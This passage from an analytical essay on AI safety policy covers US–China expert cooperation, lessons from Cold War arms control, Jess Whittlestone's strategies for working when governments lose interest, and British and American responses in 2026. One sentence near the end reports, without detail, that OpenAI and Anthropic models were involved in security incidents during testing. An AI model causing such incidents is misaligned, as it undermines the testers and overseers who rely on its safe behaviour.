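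Contacts between experts have also survived the rivalry. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research grew under Trump's second administration while cooperation on policy broke down. Its examples include a shared glossary of AI terms from Brookings and Tsinghua University. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written for a planned dialogue between the two governments on AI safety, finds that in both countries the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to act on what they find. This is the most convincing part of Kalish's case, because the experts still took part in discussions, or at least had contact with people who did, but could not make the decisions.

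Adler's history suggests a further correction, because the arms controllers had their greatest success while the superpowers were still rivals, although relations had begun to improve by 1972. Both governments needed the arms controllers' ideas because of that rivalry. Competition seems to favour some proposals over others. Defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons helps a state compete, so these parts of the network's programme survived in Washington. A limit on the most capable models looks like a sacrifice unless the rival accepts it too. It is too early to say that the revival of late 2026 refutes Kalish, because he asked about lasting influence and none of the three bills has become law.

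### Working while governments look elsewhere

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wrote about the same loss of interest from inside the network. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* responded to the change of tone at the Paris summit by suggesting three approaches. Advocates could try to make politicians or the public care more. They could take political interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce AI risk while serving another aim. Or they could prepare proposals for when interest returned, perhaps after an alarming new capability or a public failure. Whittlestone wanted different organisations to pursue all three at once.

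Persuasion has had more effect on Parliament than on ministers. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatures made the demand respectable, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Serving other aims has worked better. Kyle justified renaming the British institute by presenting security as a condition of economic growth, which gave a government preoccupied with growth a reason to keep funding the institute. Whittlestone had suggested using AI to develop vaccines, which would also help against pathogens designed with AI. The Treasury's biosecurity package closely resembles that suggestion, though there is no evidence that it came from her. The package also meets her condition that the other benefit be genuine,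 because better surveillance would help detect natural outbreaks too.

A drawback of this approach is that a worry that serves no other aim is easy to drop. The American testing office now concentrates on a list of risks that does not include loss of human control. The British institute kept the subject partly because its leaders personally cared about it.

Whittlestone was right that an incident could bring back attention. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the institute's extra £120 million to pressure on governments after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. The institute was ready to use the money. In the United States, ideas such as licensing and compulsory audits had circulated for three years, and members of Congress could turn them into bills within months.

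Britain was less ready to legislate. When the pressure came in the autumn of 2026, ministers had no frontier AI bill, so they had to add new powers to a cybersecurity bill.
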